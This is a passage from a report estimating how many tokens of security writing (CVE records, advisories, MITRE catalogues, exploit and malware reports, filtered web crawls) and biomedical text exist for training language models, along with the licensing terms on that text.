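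The CVE list is the best documented of these sources. It is a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker could use. Each CVE record gives one flaw a number and a short description. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) copies the records into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and adds details such as severity scores.

### Three counts of vulnerability records

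Three teams have published token counts for vulnerability records. For RedSage, Suryanto and colleagues collected 194,134 NVD records averaging 310 tokens, or 60 million in all. *PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), which describes training corpora from the security company Trend Micro, covers 559,054 vulnerability entries averaging 175 tokens, or 98 million in all. Santillana (2026) used 87,998 NVD records averaging about 130 tokens, or 11.4 million in all, in training *VectraYX-Nano*, a very small Spanish-language security model.

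None of these counts is close to the number of CVE records that existed at the time. Suryanto and colleagues have about two thirds of the roughly 295,000 records that existed when they downloaded theirs in September 2025. Santillana has less than a third of the records that existed at the start of 2026. Yu and colleagues have more than twice as many entries as the roughly 260,000 CVE records that existed at the start of 2025.

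Some of the extra PRIMUS entries may describe flaws that never received a CVE number. Jericho (2026) reports in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* that VulnDB, a commercial database, covers more than 116,000 such flaws. Adding all of them to the CVE records of early 2025 gives only about 376,000. The remaining third of the PRIMUS entries therefore probably describe the same flaws again. Trend Micro's experts drew on public databases, government advisories, intelligence-sharing platforms and underground forums, which often cover the same flaw in different words.

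Different tokenizers probably don't explain the difference between 175 and 310 tokens per entry. Suryanto and colleagues reused the company web pages and MITRE catalogue from PRIMUS, and counted 68,233,498 tokens in them with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Yu and colleagues had counted 68,233,679 in the same material. The close match suggests that both teams used the same tokenizer, though Suryanto and colleagues could have carried over the old counts.

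The difference more likely comes from how much of each record each corpus includes. Both corpora also contain 6,636 Wikipedia articles on security, presumably the same ones, but the articles average 1,442 tokens in PRIMUS and 2,305 in RedSage, 60% more. Links, tables and formatting marks can easily add that much, and a full NVD record has plenty of similar material, such as severity codes, product names and web addresses.

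Santillana's 130 tokens are harder to compare because he trained his own tokenizer, with a vocabulary of only 16,384 pieces. Its training data included technical text, so it may keep common security terms whole. His corpus also has 50,601 NVD records translated into Spanish, which add 8.8 million tokens (about 174 each) but no new vulnerabilities.

### How many CVE records there are now

The CVE catalogue had passed 308,000 records by about the end of 2025, according to Vectra AI's *CVE explained*. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives monthly counts from the CVE Program's files, which add up to 47,801 new records in 2025 and 100,928 in 2026 up to 21 November. The current total is therefore about 409,000, with roughly a quarter dating from 2026.

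NIST's *NVD Dashboard* showed 246,954 vulnerabilities in April 2024. Epoch AI's table lists another 75,000 records from May 2024 to the end of 2025, which brings the total to 322,000, about 5% more than Vectra AI's figure. The total may be higher because NIST included records that their issuers had withdrawn.

In February 2026, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) predicted about 43,757 new CVE records for the year. By the end of April the count was running 46% above the forecast, and Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, attributed almost all of the excess to two organizations that had greatly increased their output. FIRST then raised its forecast to about 66,000, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The count passed that figure in September. Monthly totals rose from 4,275 in January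 to 17,004 in October.

Part of the early rise came from GitHub and the security company VulnCheck, which had expanded their cataloguing and were adding old flaws that had no records, according to Help Net Security. That explains the numbers later in the year much less well. Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI tools, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Anthropic's search program, Glasswing, accounts for only 442 records, about 0.5% of the year's total.

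Rival counts for 2026 differ by a few percent. VulnCheck had 100,222 on 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. This hardly affects a token estimate, since the published averages for one record differ by a factor of 2.4:

low: 409,000 records × 130 tokens = 53 million tokens

high: 409,000 records × 310 tokens = 127 million tokens

At 7,400 tokens per article, 127 million tokens equals about 17,000 biomedical papers. The PMC Open Access Subset adds that many about every ten days.

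At the current pace, new records will add little text. If 17,000 appear every month, a year of them adds 27 to 63 million tokens, and even a million records a year would add no more than 310 million. Their advantage for training is that they are new to any base model whose data ends in 2025. VulnDB's staff counted 44,146 vulnerabilities in 2025 against more than 48,000 CVE records, so by their count about 4,000 of the records did not describe a distinct vulnerability.

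### Advisories

Software makers and open-source projects also publish advisories, which tell users about a flaw and how to fix it. *State of Vulnerabilities 2026* (2026), a report by Mondoo, which sells vulnerability-management software, analyzes more than 768,000 advisories. Many are near-copies of a CVE record, while others explain the flaw at length.

For the average length, take 175 tokens, as in the PRIMUS vulnerability entries, as the low value. The high value is 855 tokens, the average for a page from a security company's website in PRIMUS. Suppose also that between a quarter and three quarters of the text is new compared with the CVE records:

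low: 768,000 advisories × 175 tokens × 0.25 = 34 million tokens

high: 768,000 advisories × 855 tokens × 0.75 = 493 million tokens

This range is much wider than the one for CVE records because both the length and the new share are guesses. Mondoo also counts 193,000 malicious software packages with no CVE number. If a large part of the 768,000 are notices about such packages, the low value is more realistic, because these notices may contain little beyond the package's name.

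### Reference catalogues

MITRE, a US non-profit, runs three reference catalogues that security workers widely use. ATT&CK describes methods attackers have used, CAPEC describes general patterns of attack, and CWE lists the kinds of programming mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. The OWASP Foundation publishes guidance on web application security, which is also widely used.

These catalogues total only 3,715 documents and 10.5 million tokens in RedSage: 8.0 million tokens from ATT&CK, 1.6 million from CWE, 0.5 million from OWASP and 0.4 million from CAPEC. Anyone can download the MITRE catalogues whole, so this count is nearly complete and is the most reliable figure for any security source.

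Even so, the token count depends on the format. Yu and colleagues converted ATT&CK into 3,432 short notes totalling 2.4 million tokens, less than a third of the RedSage figure for the same catalogue. For RedSage, Suryanto and colleagues kept the layout of the MITRE website, where the description of how a group used a technique can appear on both the group's page and the technique's page. With the shorter version of ATT&CK, all the catalogues together contain about 5 million tokens.

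### What the curated collections contain

The largest published collections of hand-picked security text are PRIMUS-Seed (191 million tokens), RedSage-Seed (150 million) and an additional collection for RedSage (700 million). They total just over a billion tokens, but less than a third of that is distinct writing about security.

The additional collection shrinks the most. Computer-education websites supplied 319 million of its tokens, mostly tutorials on programming and general computer science. Another 203 million came from the RFC series, the documents that define internet standards. Some RFCs deal with encryption or authentication, but most describe how networks work. Their token count is probably inflated, because RFCs are plain text with many indented lines, and GPT-2's tokenizer tends to use a separate token for each space of an indent. The remaining tokens are 60 million from NVD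 records, 68 million reused from PRIMUS, 30 million from NIST publications and 20 million from security news.

RedSage-Seed has a similar problem. More than half of it, 79 million tokens, is documentation for command-line programs. Most of that is supposed to be cheat sheets, each a brief list of examples for one command, but the 5,335 sheets average 11,216 tokens, longer than a typical journal article. The longest has 543,349. At a more plausible 300 tokens each, they would total 1.6 million tokens instead of 60 million, so there may be an error in the processing or in the table.

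PRIMUS-Seed is more specialized, but 51% of its tokens are vulnerability entries and 34% come from security companies' websites, which include product descriptions and company profiles. The 6,499 items labeled as books are single pages, equivalent to perhaps twenty books in total.

The next table excludes general computing text and counts repeated material once. It treats the NVD records in RedSage as repeats of the PRIMUS vulnerability entries.

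| Collection | Published total (millions of tokens) | General computing | Repeated elsewhere | Distinct security text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMUS-Seed | 191 | 0 | 12 | 179 |
| RedSage-Seed | 150 | 79 | 0 | 71 |
| RedSage's additional collection | 700 | 522 | 128 | 50 |
| All three | 1,041 | 601 | 140 | 300 |

Tutorials and internet standards may be worth including when training a general security assistant, because understanding network attacks requires knowing how networks work. But a recent base model's pretraining data probably already includes most of this material.

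The number of security articles found in Wikipedia depends partly on where researchers draw the line between security and general computing. Yu and colleagues started from Wikipedia's "Computer Security" category and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which subcategories belonged, which yielded 6,636 articles. Santillana searched the smaller Spanish Wikipedia for 65 keywords and kept 53,590 articles, eight times as many. Those articles supply 82 million of the 170 million tokens in his corpus. Another 42 million come from film subtitles and other conversation, so databases and technical writing about security make up only a small part of the corpus.

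### Technical write-ups, news and guidance

Vulnerability entries, catalogues and brief threat records account for 111 million of the 300 million distinct tokens. The other 189 million are prose from technical write-ups, encyclopedia articles, news, government guidance, documentation for security tools, and company web pages.

Technical write-ups, which explain step by step how someone tested or broke into a system, are among the most detailed security texts. RedSage-Seed has 4,032 documents on offensive techniques, totaling 38 million tokens. They average 9,478 tokens, about the length of a biomedical paper. Solutions to practice contests average 18,472 tokens, though much of that may be commands and program output copied into the text.

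All these collections are samples, since their builders chose a limited number of websites. A larger collection gives a rough upper value. *SecureBERT 2.0* (Aghaei, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cisco model that reads and classifies security text. Its training data includes 257 million tokens of selected articles, reports and blogs, as well as the 1.07 billion tokens used for an earlier version. Together these make 1.33 billion tokens, compared with the 189 million above. The true amount could be higher, but the remaining text is mostly on ordinary websites, and finding it means filtering a web crawl.

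### Exploit archives and malware reports

An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a vulnerability. Public archives collect exploits, mainly so defenders can test their own systems. The estimates for these archives and for malware reports are the weakest in this survey of security text, because they rely on entry counts from people who built training sets. The true totals would have to come from the archives' operators.

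Santillana's database has 27,121 exploit entries with 3.3 million tokens, only about 120 each, which is enough for a title and a short description. He also translated 2,385 entries from a public archive into Spanish, at about 545 tokens each. Suppose that the archives hold no more than 100,000 distinct entries altogether:

low: 27,000 entries × 120 tokens = 3 million tokens

high: 100,000 entries × 545 tokens = 55 million tokens

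Full entries often consist mainly of program code, which these figures leave out as far as possible.

Malware reports are even harder to count. Trend Micro's experts listed 11,317 threat reports for PRIMUS, but the entries average 83 tokens, or about 60 words, so they must be summaries. The 7,301 malware entries average 187 tokens. Full reports are much longer. Santillana's 300 entries from malware reference sites average about 2,300 tokens, the news articles in RedSage average 1,431, and the blog posts and news in PRIMUS average 3,310. Taking 11,317 as the low number of public reports and 200,000 as a guess at the high one gives:

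low: 11,317 reports × 1,431 tokens = 16 million tokens

high: 200,000 reports × 3,310 tokens = 662 million tokens

The high value is 41 times the low one. Many of these reports appear on company blogs that the estimate for write-ups already covers, so the total below counts only half of them. Security companies also sell many of their threat reports to subscribers, and no estimate of public text includes those.

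### Why source code and program files are a separate category

Software source code is a far larger body of text than the writing about software counted so far. The Linux kernel alone has about 40 million lines. At ten tokens per line, that is 400 million tokens, more than all the distinct security text in the three curated collections.

Program files, or binaries, are larger still. They hold the instructions a processor runs, which analysts usually read as assembly code, with one short line per instruction. A program with 10 megabytes of instructions, at four bytes each, has 2.5 million lines of assembly. At eight tokens per line, that is 20 million tokens, so fifteen such programs would match the 300 million tokens of security prose.

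Anyone can also make more binaries from the same source code. A compiler, which turns source code into a binary, produces a different file for each type of processor and choice of settings. Like the computed properties of molecules, these extra versions add tokens but almost no information beyond what is in the source code. Malware is an exception because malware writers rarely publish their source code.

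In a review of earlier work, Yu and colleagues found that most pretraining for security used assembly code and other data that is not ordinary language. They argue that such training adds little to a model's general knowledge of security. Aghaei and colleagues, who count code separately from text, used 53 million tokens of code and 13.6 billion tokens of text. Of the code tokens, 2.1 million came from their collection of vulnerable programs. These counts cover only what they chose to include, so they don't show how much code exists.

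Adding code to the total would make it meaningless, because almost any program can serve as practice material for finding flaws, and base models already train on a great deal of code. But a model can still learn about security from code after the security prose runs out, so a limit on text applies to written knowledge and much less to skill with code.

### The total

| Source | Documents | Tokens (millions) | Tokens without overlaps (millions) | Confidence |
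|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE records | 409,000 | 53–127 | 53–127 | High for the number, moderate for the length |
| Other advisories | 768,000 | 134–657 | 34–493 | Low: length and share of new text assumed |
| Reference catalogues | 3,700 | 5–11 | 5–11 | High: nearly complete counts |
| Write-ups, news, guidance and company pages | – | 189–1,330 | 189–1,330 | Low: low value from samples, high value from one company's private corpus |
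| Exploit archives | 27,000–100,000 | 3–55 | 3–55 | Very low: number of entries assumed |
| Malware and threat reports | 11,000–200,000 | 16–662 | 8–331 | Very low: number, length and overlap assumed |
| All sources | – | – | 292–2,347 | Moderate for the order of magnitude |

The high total is probably too high, since Cisco's corpus includes some advisories and threat reports that also appear in other rows.

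Biomedical papers, preprints, abstracts and protocols hold 49 to 94 billion tokens, about 80 times as much text as the security sources in the table, comparing the geometric midpoints of the two ranges. The ratio could be as low as 20 or as high as 320. Including life-science patents raises the central figure to about 90. Much of the gap comes from counting only text that someone has already gathered in one place. A few archives collect biomedical journal articles, but security researchers often publish on their own websites. Suryanto and colleagues took roughly 8 billion tokens of security text from a web crawl, more than three times the highest total in the table.

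## Specialist text filtered out of web crawls

Model developers find security text on ordinary websites by filtering a copy of the web. Most start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that regularly saves snapshots of billions of pages, or from a cleaned version of it such as FineWeb. These filters have yielded between 0.2 billion and about 36 billion unique tokens labelled as security text. The upper figure is about fifteen times the highest total from counting security sources individually. For science, similar methods have yielded hundreds of billions of tokens. These totals depend heavily on how each team set its filter, and much of the text that passes may be off topic.

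### Training a classifier and choosing a threshold

Yu and colleagues built most of their PRIMUS pretraining corpus by filtering FineWeb. They trained TinyBERT, a very small language model, to distinguish the texts in PRIMUS-Seed, their hand-picked security collection, from ten times as many texts drawn at random from FineWeb. The resulting classifier scores each text from 0 to 1, with higher scores for texts that look more like the security examples. A large model would cost too much to run on trillions of tokens.

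Lowering the score threshold for keeping a text brings in more security text, but also more unrelated text. To choose a threshold, Yu and colleagues split the scores into bands, drew 50 texts at random from each, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify them as security-related or not. More than 60% of the sampled texts in the higher bands were about security. The share fell below half for scores under 0.003, so they set the threshold there and kept 15.3 billion tokens. A threshold of 0.9 would have kept 1.21 billion.

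The classifier's score is not a probability, so a cut-off as low as 0.003 can be reasonable. Short vulnerability entries make up 83% of the texts in PRIMUS-Seed, so the classifier probably learned to recognize mainly those and would give an ordinary article about passwords a low score even though it is relevant. The threshold therefore has to be interpreted using the check by band, which is imprecise. With 50 texts, a measured share of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and GPT-4o also makes mistakes.

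### Removing the copies

FineWeb contains many copies of some pages that stayed online for years. Its makers removed duplicates within each snapshot of the web but not between snapshots, because models trained on that version did better in their tests.

To find the copies, Yu and colleagues used MinHash, a standard method. It cuts each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 short fingerprints from them. If s is the share of runs that two documents have in common, counted against all the runs in either, then s is also the chance that they agree on any one fingerprint. The fingerprints come in 14 groups of eight, and two documents count as duplicates if they agree on a whole group. The probability of that is

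1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

Two documents that share 90% of their runs of words are almost certain to match. The chance of a match falls to 77% when they share 75% of their runs, and to 5% when they share half. The method therefore reliably catches pages that differ only in a header or a date, and it almost never removes separately written articles on the same subject.

| Score threshold | Documents before (millions) | Documents after (millions) | Tokens before (billions) | Tokens after (billions) |
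|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 20.3 | 3.4 | 15.30 | 2.57 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.21 | 0.23 |

At the lower threshold each distinct document had appeared about six times on average, and at the higher one about five times.

The FineWeb team had found that removing duplicates across snapshots made its models worse, so Yu and colleagues ran their own test. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two epochs on the 0.23 billion deduplicated tokens that scored above 0.9 and, separately, on 0.23 billion tokens drawn at random from the raw 1.21 billion. The model trained on deduplicated text did significantly better on a set of multiple-choice security tests.

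The two sets were equal in tokens but not in content. The random draw took 19% of the raw text. If every document had 5.13 copies, the chance that at least one copy of a given document was in the draw is

1 − 0.81⁵·¹³ ≈ 0.66,

so the raw sample held at most about two thirds of the distinct documents, and fewer if some pages had many more copies than others. The experiment is good evidence that new text beats repeats when the training budget is fixed. It says little about a trainer who can afford all 1.21 billion tokens, because Yu and colleagues did not compare the small clean set with the whole raw one.

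*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), cites earlier evidence that widely copied pages tend to be of higher quality. The Olmo developers removed the copies anyway, which cut their web collection from 38.7 to 9.7 billion pages. They then repeated the pages with the highest quality scores, using them up to seven times.

### A second filter of the same crawl

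To build RedSage, Suryanto and colleagues also filtered FineWeb, and selected about six times as much text. Their copy had 104 snapshots from 2013 to December 2024, with 24.5 billion documents and 17.2 trillion tokens. They selected 89.8 billion tokens, about half a percent of the total.

The two teams trained their classifiers on very different examples. Suryanto and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a larger model than TinyBERT, on 4.62 million texts from Reddit, StackExchange and arXiv. The labels came from forum categories, tags and keywords. Forum discussions cover far more of the subject than vulnerability entries do, which may explain why this filter selected so much text. The labels are also less reliable, since a post in a security forum may be about something else.

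The 46.8 billion tokens left in RedSage's corpus after deduplication include an unknown amount of replay text. The published 47.9% reduction compares this mixture with the security text alone, so it understates how much text deduplication removed.

The remaining security text can be put between 19.9 billion and 36.0 billion tokens. The replay text started at 30% of 89.8 billion tokens, or 26.9 billion. If all of it survived, 19.9 billion of the 46.8 billion remaining tokens are security text. If both kinds of text shrank by the same proportion, the security part is 46.8 / 1.3 = 36.0 billion. The true figure is probably nearer the lower limit, because the replay text was a random sample from a much larger collection and would have held few copies of any one page, while the security selection took every copy it found.

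Both teams used 14 groups of eight fingerprints to deduplicate their text, so the method does not explain why one ended with 2.57 billion tokens and the other with 20 to 36 billion.

Suryanto and colleagues trained on 11.7 billion tokens, the most recent quarter of the mixture. If that quarter had the same share of security text as the whole mixture, it included 5 to 9 billion tokens of security text.

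### How a small error rate fills a corpus

On a validation set, 93.8% of the texts that the RedSage classifier accepted really were about security (its precision), and it found 90.2% of those that were (its recall). These figures do not carry over to a web crawl, where security pages are much rarer. If π is the share of pages that are really about security, R the recall and F the share of other pages that the classifier wrongly accepts, then

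precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

When specialist documents are a very small share of a crawl (π), even a low false-positive rate (F) can make up much of what a filter selects. The RedSage filter selected 125 million of 24.5 billion documents. If it wrongly accepted one document in 400 (0.25%), about 61 million of the selected documents, or about half, would be errors.

| Share of other pages wrongly accepted | Wrongly selected documents (millions) | Share of the selection about security |
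|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 24 | 80% |
| 0.25% | 61 | 51% |
| 0.4% | 98 | 22% |

The validation results and the reported accuracy of 97.3% together imply that about 17% of the validation texts were about security and that the classifier wrongly accepted about 1.2% of the others. At that rate it would have selected some 300 million irrelevant documents from FineWeb, more than twice its total selection, so its false-positive rate on the crawl must have been lower. That is plausible, because a recipe or a football report is easier to reject than an article about software. But these figures don't show whether the rate was 0.05% or 0.4%.

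Suryanto and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy only on the validation set. Checking a sample of a few hundred selected pages would take little work and would show how much of the selected text is relevant. Yu and colleagues did sample the crawl, and found more irrelevant text than a validation score would have suggested. If between half and nine tenths of the RedSage selection is relevant, its 20 to 36 billion tokens contain 10 to 32 billion tokens of security text. Judging by the score bands, at least half of the 2.57 billion tokens in PRIMUS should also be relevant.

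Off-topic pages have some use in training because they act somewhat like unplanned replay data, but they inflate any estimate of how much security text exists.

### Security corpora from other crawls

The amount of text recovered depends on the crawl as well as the classifier. Trend Micro built another dataset, *Primus-Nemotron-CC*, by applying the same kind of TinyBERT classifier to a different cleaned crawl. The filter kept texts that scored between 0.0175 and 0.98, which yielded 8.31 billion tokens. Deduplication removed only 8% of them and left 7.63 billion, three times as many as FineWeb had yielded, even though the lower limit was stricter than for FineWeb.

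The loss is small because the source crawl, which Su, Kong and colleagues describe in *Nemotron-CC*, had already been deduplicated across all its snapshots. The crawl holds 4.4 trillion tokens of original text and 1.9 trillion tokens written by language models. If the security selection has the same proportions, about 2.3 billion of its 7.63 billion tokens are synthetic. MinHash usually misses pages that a model has reworded, so the corpus may well contain the same facts twice.

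Kassianik and colleagues decided against filtering an existing collection for Foundation-Sec-8B. Security writing is full of code, abbreviations and broken sentences, so language-detection software often fails to recognize it as English. FineWeb keeps a page only if that software gives English a score of at least 0.65, and Kassianik and colleagues found that this rule would drop valuable text such as CVE descriptions. Any security corpus drawn from FineWeb has presumably lost some of this material before the classifier runs.

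They built their own crawler instead. It started from a list of security websites and followed the links on a page only if the page passed a relevance test. They also wrote separate programs for sites they knew to be good or that a general crawler could not easily read. They first tested relevance with a list of about 800 security terms, which caught most relevant pages but let through far too many irrelevant ones. They then had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite label 26,000 documents, half of them relevant, and trained a small classifier on the labels. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.924, a measure that combines precision and recall.

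Starting a crawl from security sites makes a classifier of this quality much more useful. Suppose that precision and recall were both 92.4% on a test set that was half security text. The classifier would then wrongly accept 7.6% of pages on other subjects. In a crawl where one page in ten is relevant, 57% of the pages it accepted would be about security, compared with 6% in a crawl like FineWeb, where perhaps one page in 200 is relevant.

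Standard quality filters also did badly on security text. Kassianik and colleagues had a leading language model label 1,000 random documents from their crawl for quality and relevance, then checked which of the good ones each filter would have discarded. These included pages from the CVE and MITRE ATT&CK databases, and the team dropped most of the rules based on simple text patterns.

Of the more than 4 TiB that the crawlers gathered, about 5.1 billion tokens remained for training. That count includes some repeated text, because the team duplicated documents about attackers' methods that it considered especially good. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the same group, gives 8 billion tokens for the same base model. The larger number may count repeated passes or text added later. Until someone reconciles the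 two figures, 5 to 8 billion tokens is the safest range to report.

Aghaei and colleagues, also at Cisco, list the parts of the SecureBERT 2.0 corpus separately. Crawled web text, filtered with keyword rules and small classifiers, supplies 12.23 billion of its 13.62 billion text tokens, or 90%. That is 48 times the 257 million tokens from articles, reports and blogs that the team selected by hand.

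| Corpus | Starting point | Tokens selected (billions) | Tokens after deduplication (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMUS, threshold 0.9 | FineWeb | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| PRIMUS, threshold 0.003 | FineWeb | 15.3 | 2.57 |
| Primus-Nemotron-CC | Nemotron-CC | 8.31 | 7.63 |
| RedSage, without replay | FineWeb | 89.8 | 20–36 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Own crawl | – | 5.1 or 8 |
| SecureBERT 2.0, web part | Open web crawl | – | 12.2 |

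Excluding the stricter PRIMUS threshold, the corpora range from 2.6 to 36 billion tokens. Allowing for irrelevant pages, the open web probably contains 2 to 30 billion unique tokens of English security prose, and about 10 billion is a reasonable middle estimate. That middle estimate is several times the highest total for the known sources, but the two overlap because web crawls also include blogs and company pages.

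Some teams choose not to train on large volumes of raw web text. *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) describes security models trained instead on synthetic text generated from a compact collection that experts had checked.

### Medicine and science

In medicine, too, people filter web pages by subject. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), which describes web data for a medical text-reading model, prompts a language model to assign each page to exactly one health topic, or to "Others" if the page is too short, mostly menus or not clearly about health. A separate prompt awards points for quality, for example one for a clear focus on a medical subject and another for usable information with little noise. The quality score is useful because a page about health, such as one selling vitamin pills, may still be worthless for training.

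The best scientific writing on the web is often in PDFs rather than ordinary web pages. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) extracts 3 trillion tokens, on all subjects, from PDFs in Common Crawl. Hugging Face, which also made FineWeb, turned to PDFs after it had more or less used up the archive's web pages.

The Olmo developers assembled a more academic collection. Their crawler focused on university sites and paper repositories, followed websites' instructions for crawlers, and did not bypass paywalls. It gathered 238 million distinct PDFs up to December 2024. Text extraction and filters for language and spam reduced them to 160 million. Removing near-duplicates left 156 million, and removing documents with private personal information left 148 million. A final set of rules reduced the total to 108 million, although the training data table lists 101 million, with 972 billion tokens.

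The last step removed 27% of the remaining documents, among others those that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. Those rules make sense for removing price lists and accounts, but they may also discard laboratory reports and clinical data.

Deduplication removed only 2.3% of the PDFs, compared with 75% of the web pages. The PDFs had no identical copies before this step. The test for duplicates also tolerated more differences than the Common Pile's, which missed most of the likely overlap between peS2o and PubMed Central. This test targets pairs that are at least 75% similar, so two documents would usually still match with scattered differences in about one word in 33, compared with one in 190 for the Common Pile. A preprint and a heavily revised journal version would still often both remain in the dataset.

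Intern-S1, an open-weight scientific model, used even more text. Its developers continued training a Qwen3 model on 5 trillion tokens, of which over 2.5 trillion were scientific, according to *Intern-S1* (2025). The scientific text covers mathematics, physics, chemistry, life science, earth science and materials science. It came from PDFs on the web and in archived libraries, and from web pages that classifiers selected.

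Extracting the text also takes computing. A fast program can read most PDF pages but garbles equations, while a model that processes an image of the page does better but takes 20 times as long. The Intern-S1 team sent only the difficult pages to the slower model, 5% of those from archived libraries and 3% of those from the web. With 5% of pages read twice, the total computing time is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 times that of the fast program alone, compared with 20 times if the slower model read every page. Quality filters then removed about 20% of the tokens from the libraries and half of the PDFs from the web.

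Errors are a problem here too. To find scientific web pages, the team had a strong language model label examples, then trained smaller classifiers on them. People who checked the output found that the share of text from the intended fields had risen from 2% to 50%, so half was still off-target. The 2.5 trillion training tokens may also include repeated text and pages rewritten by a model, since the team had a language model rewrite whole websites when their content was informative but badly presented. The amount of distinct scientific writing must be smaller.

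### Why these totals exceed the repository counts

The Olmo PDFs hold 972 billion tokens, 10 to 20 times the 49 to 94 billion estimated for open biomedical papers, abstracts, preprints and protocols. Most of the difference comes from what the PDFs contain.

Many of the documents are not research papers. The collection covers 24 broad topics and includes a college archive's guide to one man's letters and an article on sacred springs in ancient Greece. Placeholder Labs publishes a stricter selection of 35.2 million documents, chosen by testing for signs of academic writing and clean extraction. These documents contain 418 billion tokens, or 43% of the total. The Olmo team's own high-quality subset is smaller, with 28.7 million documents and 240 billion tokens.

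A small share of very long documents also accounts for much of the text. The PDFs average 9,600 tokens each, the same as PubMed Central articles in the Common Pile, but the two collections are very different. According to *olmOCR*, a summary of the PDF collection, 4.5 million documents have more than 32,000 tokens each. They hold 380 billion tokens in total, an average of 84,000 each, and must be mostly books, theses and long reports. The 79 million documents with fewer than 8,000 tokens average only 4,200.

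Only part of the academic text is biomedical. In the Common Pile's version of peS2o, between 40% and 65% of the papers carry a biological or medical label, but those are openly licensed papers, and open licences are probably more common in biomedicine than in most fields. Suppose that the share in the PDFs is between 20% and 50%:

low: 418 billion tokens × 20% = 84 billion tokens

high: 418 billion tokens × 50% = 209 billion tokens

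The gap has shrunk to a factor of about two, and licences can explain the rest. The repository estimate covers only articles that anyone may reuse, whereas a crawler collects whatever it can download. At the same article lengths, the 11.8 million papers in PubMed Central alone, reusable or not, would hold 87 to 113 billion tokens. Many of the PDFs are copies of those papers, so the two estimates cannot be added.

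Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* includes the extracted PDFs as a public dataset, so a trainer can get this text without repeating the crawl. Biomedical text also appears not to have been scarce for the Intern-S1 team. They filtered life-science text strictly and materials-science text loosely because the amounts available in the two fields differed by orders of magnitude.

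## Who can obtain the text, and on what terms

Many of the papers in the Olmo PDF collection are free to download, but their owners have not given permission to republish them. Much other biomedical and security writing is not on the open web. The terms fall roughly into five levels: text that is open to any use, free to read but not to redistribute, open to analysis by programs under conditions, for sale, or secret. Copyright and contracts restrain only people who fear the consequences of ignoring them, so how much these levels matter depends on who is training the model.

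### Public domain and open licences

US patents are the largest body of text with almost no restrictions. The patent office considers their text generally free of copyright, except for passages where an applicant has claimed copyright. NIST's vulnerability data is a US government work, so it is not under copyright in the United States. The CVE Program gives everyone a free, irrevocable licence to copy and adapt its records.

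The PMC Open Access Subset, with 42 to 68 billion tokens, has more varied licence terms. PubMed Central's *PMC Article Datasets* divides it into three groups. Licences in the first allow commercial use, those in the second allow only non-commercial use, and articles in the third have a custom licence, no machine-readable licence or no licence at all. The first group includes CC BY-ND, which lets a company sell copies of an article but not adapted versions. It is unsettled whether a trained model counts as an adaptation, so a cautious developer has good reason to leave out CC BY-ND articles, as Kandpal and colleagues did for the Common Pile.

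Anyone can download the whole subset for free and without an account, according to PubMed Central's *Accessing PMC Article Datasets Using Amazon Web Services*. In August 2026 PMC removed its older bulk files, which separated commercial from non-commercial articles. Each article now has its own files and a record of its licence, so users have to sort the articles by licence themselves. PMC also deletes articles from the service without announcing it, and copies made earlier will still contain them.

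PMC thus controls how people download the articles but has little control over what they do with them afterwards. Redistributors also make users responsible for checking the licences. For example, Hugging Face hosts a dataset of PMC articles whose users must first accept that responsibility.

### Free to read, or free to mine

The 4.3 to 5.8 million PMC articles outside the Open Access Subset are free to read but mostly not to redistribute:

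low: 4.3 million articles × 7,400 tokens = 32 billion tokens

high: 5.8 million articles × 9,600 tokens = 56 billion tokens

Both figures may be too high, because this group includes scans of old papers, which tend to be short.

PubMed Central's *PMC Copyright Notice* forbids systematic downloading from the main website and tells readers to assume that ordinary copyright applies to any article without a copyright statement. Europe PMC, a related archive in Britain, also restricts bulk downloading of some articles. When a user asked why an article on the website was missing from the bulk files, Islam Hassan of Europe PMC replied that legal agreements allow some articles only to be viewed on the site (James I., 2026, *Missing full-text XML for PMC9810470 in FTP and S3 open-access dumps*).

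Some owners allow text mining, the analysis of large amounts of writing by computer, but not republication. PMC has hundreds of thousands of accepted manuscripts, which are the authors' own versions of papers that journals have agreed to publish. These manuscripts contain perhaps 1.5 to 9 billion tokens, and some also have open licences. By default, PMC permits text mining of them and other uses that fall under fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. But PMC's guide to its cloud service describes all of them as available for commercial reuse regardless of licence. A company's lawyers would probably want PMC to confirm which statement applies.

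Preprints have generous mining terms but rather restrictive licences. bioRxiv (2020) offers people and machines free and unrestricted access, including bulk access to the full text of every article. bioRxiv's *An XML Repository of All medRxiv Articles is Now Available* (2021) extends this to medRxiv. But only about 18% of the preprints on arXiv, bioRxiv, medRxiv and Research Square had a CC BY licence in mid-2024, according to Creative Commons' *Open Preprints*. If the same share held for the 300,000 to 500,000 manuscripts assumed for bioRxiv and medRxiv, trainers could freely republish only 54,000 to 90,000 under that licence. The share on these two servers may well differ, since the 18% figure combines all four.

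An open licence doesn't always guarantee permission to train on a text. Ong (2025), in *Open?*, describes publishers whose terms of service forbid text mining or AI training even on works they label open access. Authors Alliance's *Institutional Repositories and AI Scraping* (2025) concludes that university repositories without strong barriers are usually open to AI training by default, and that developers are very likely already using their contents.

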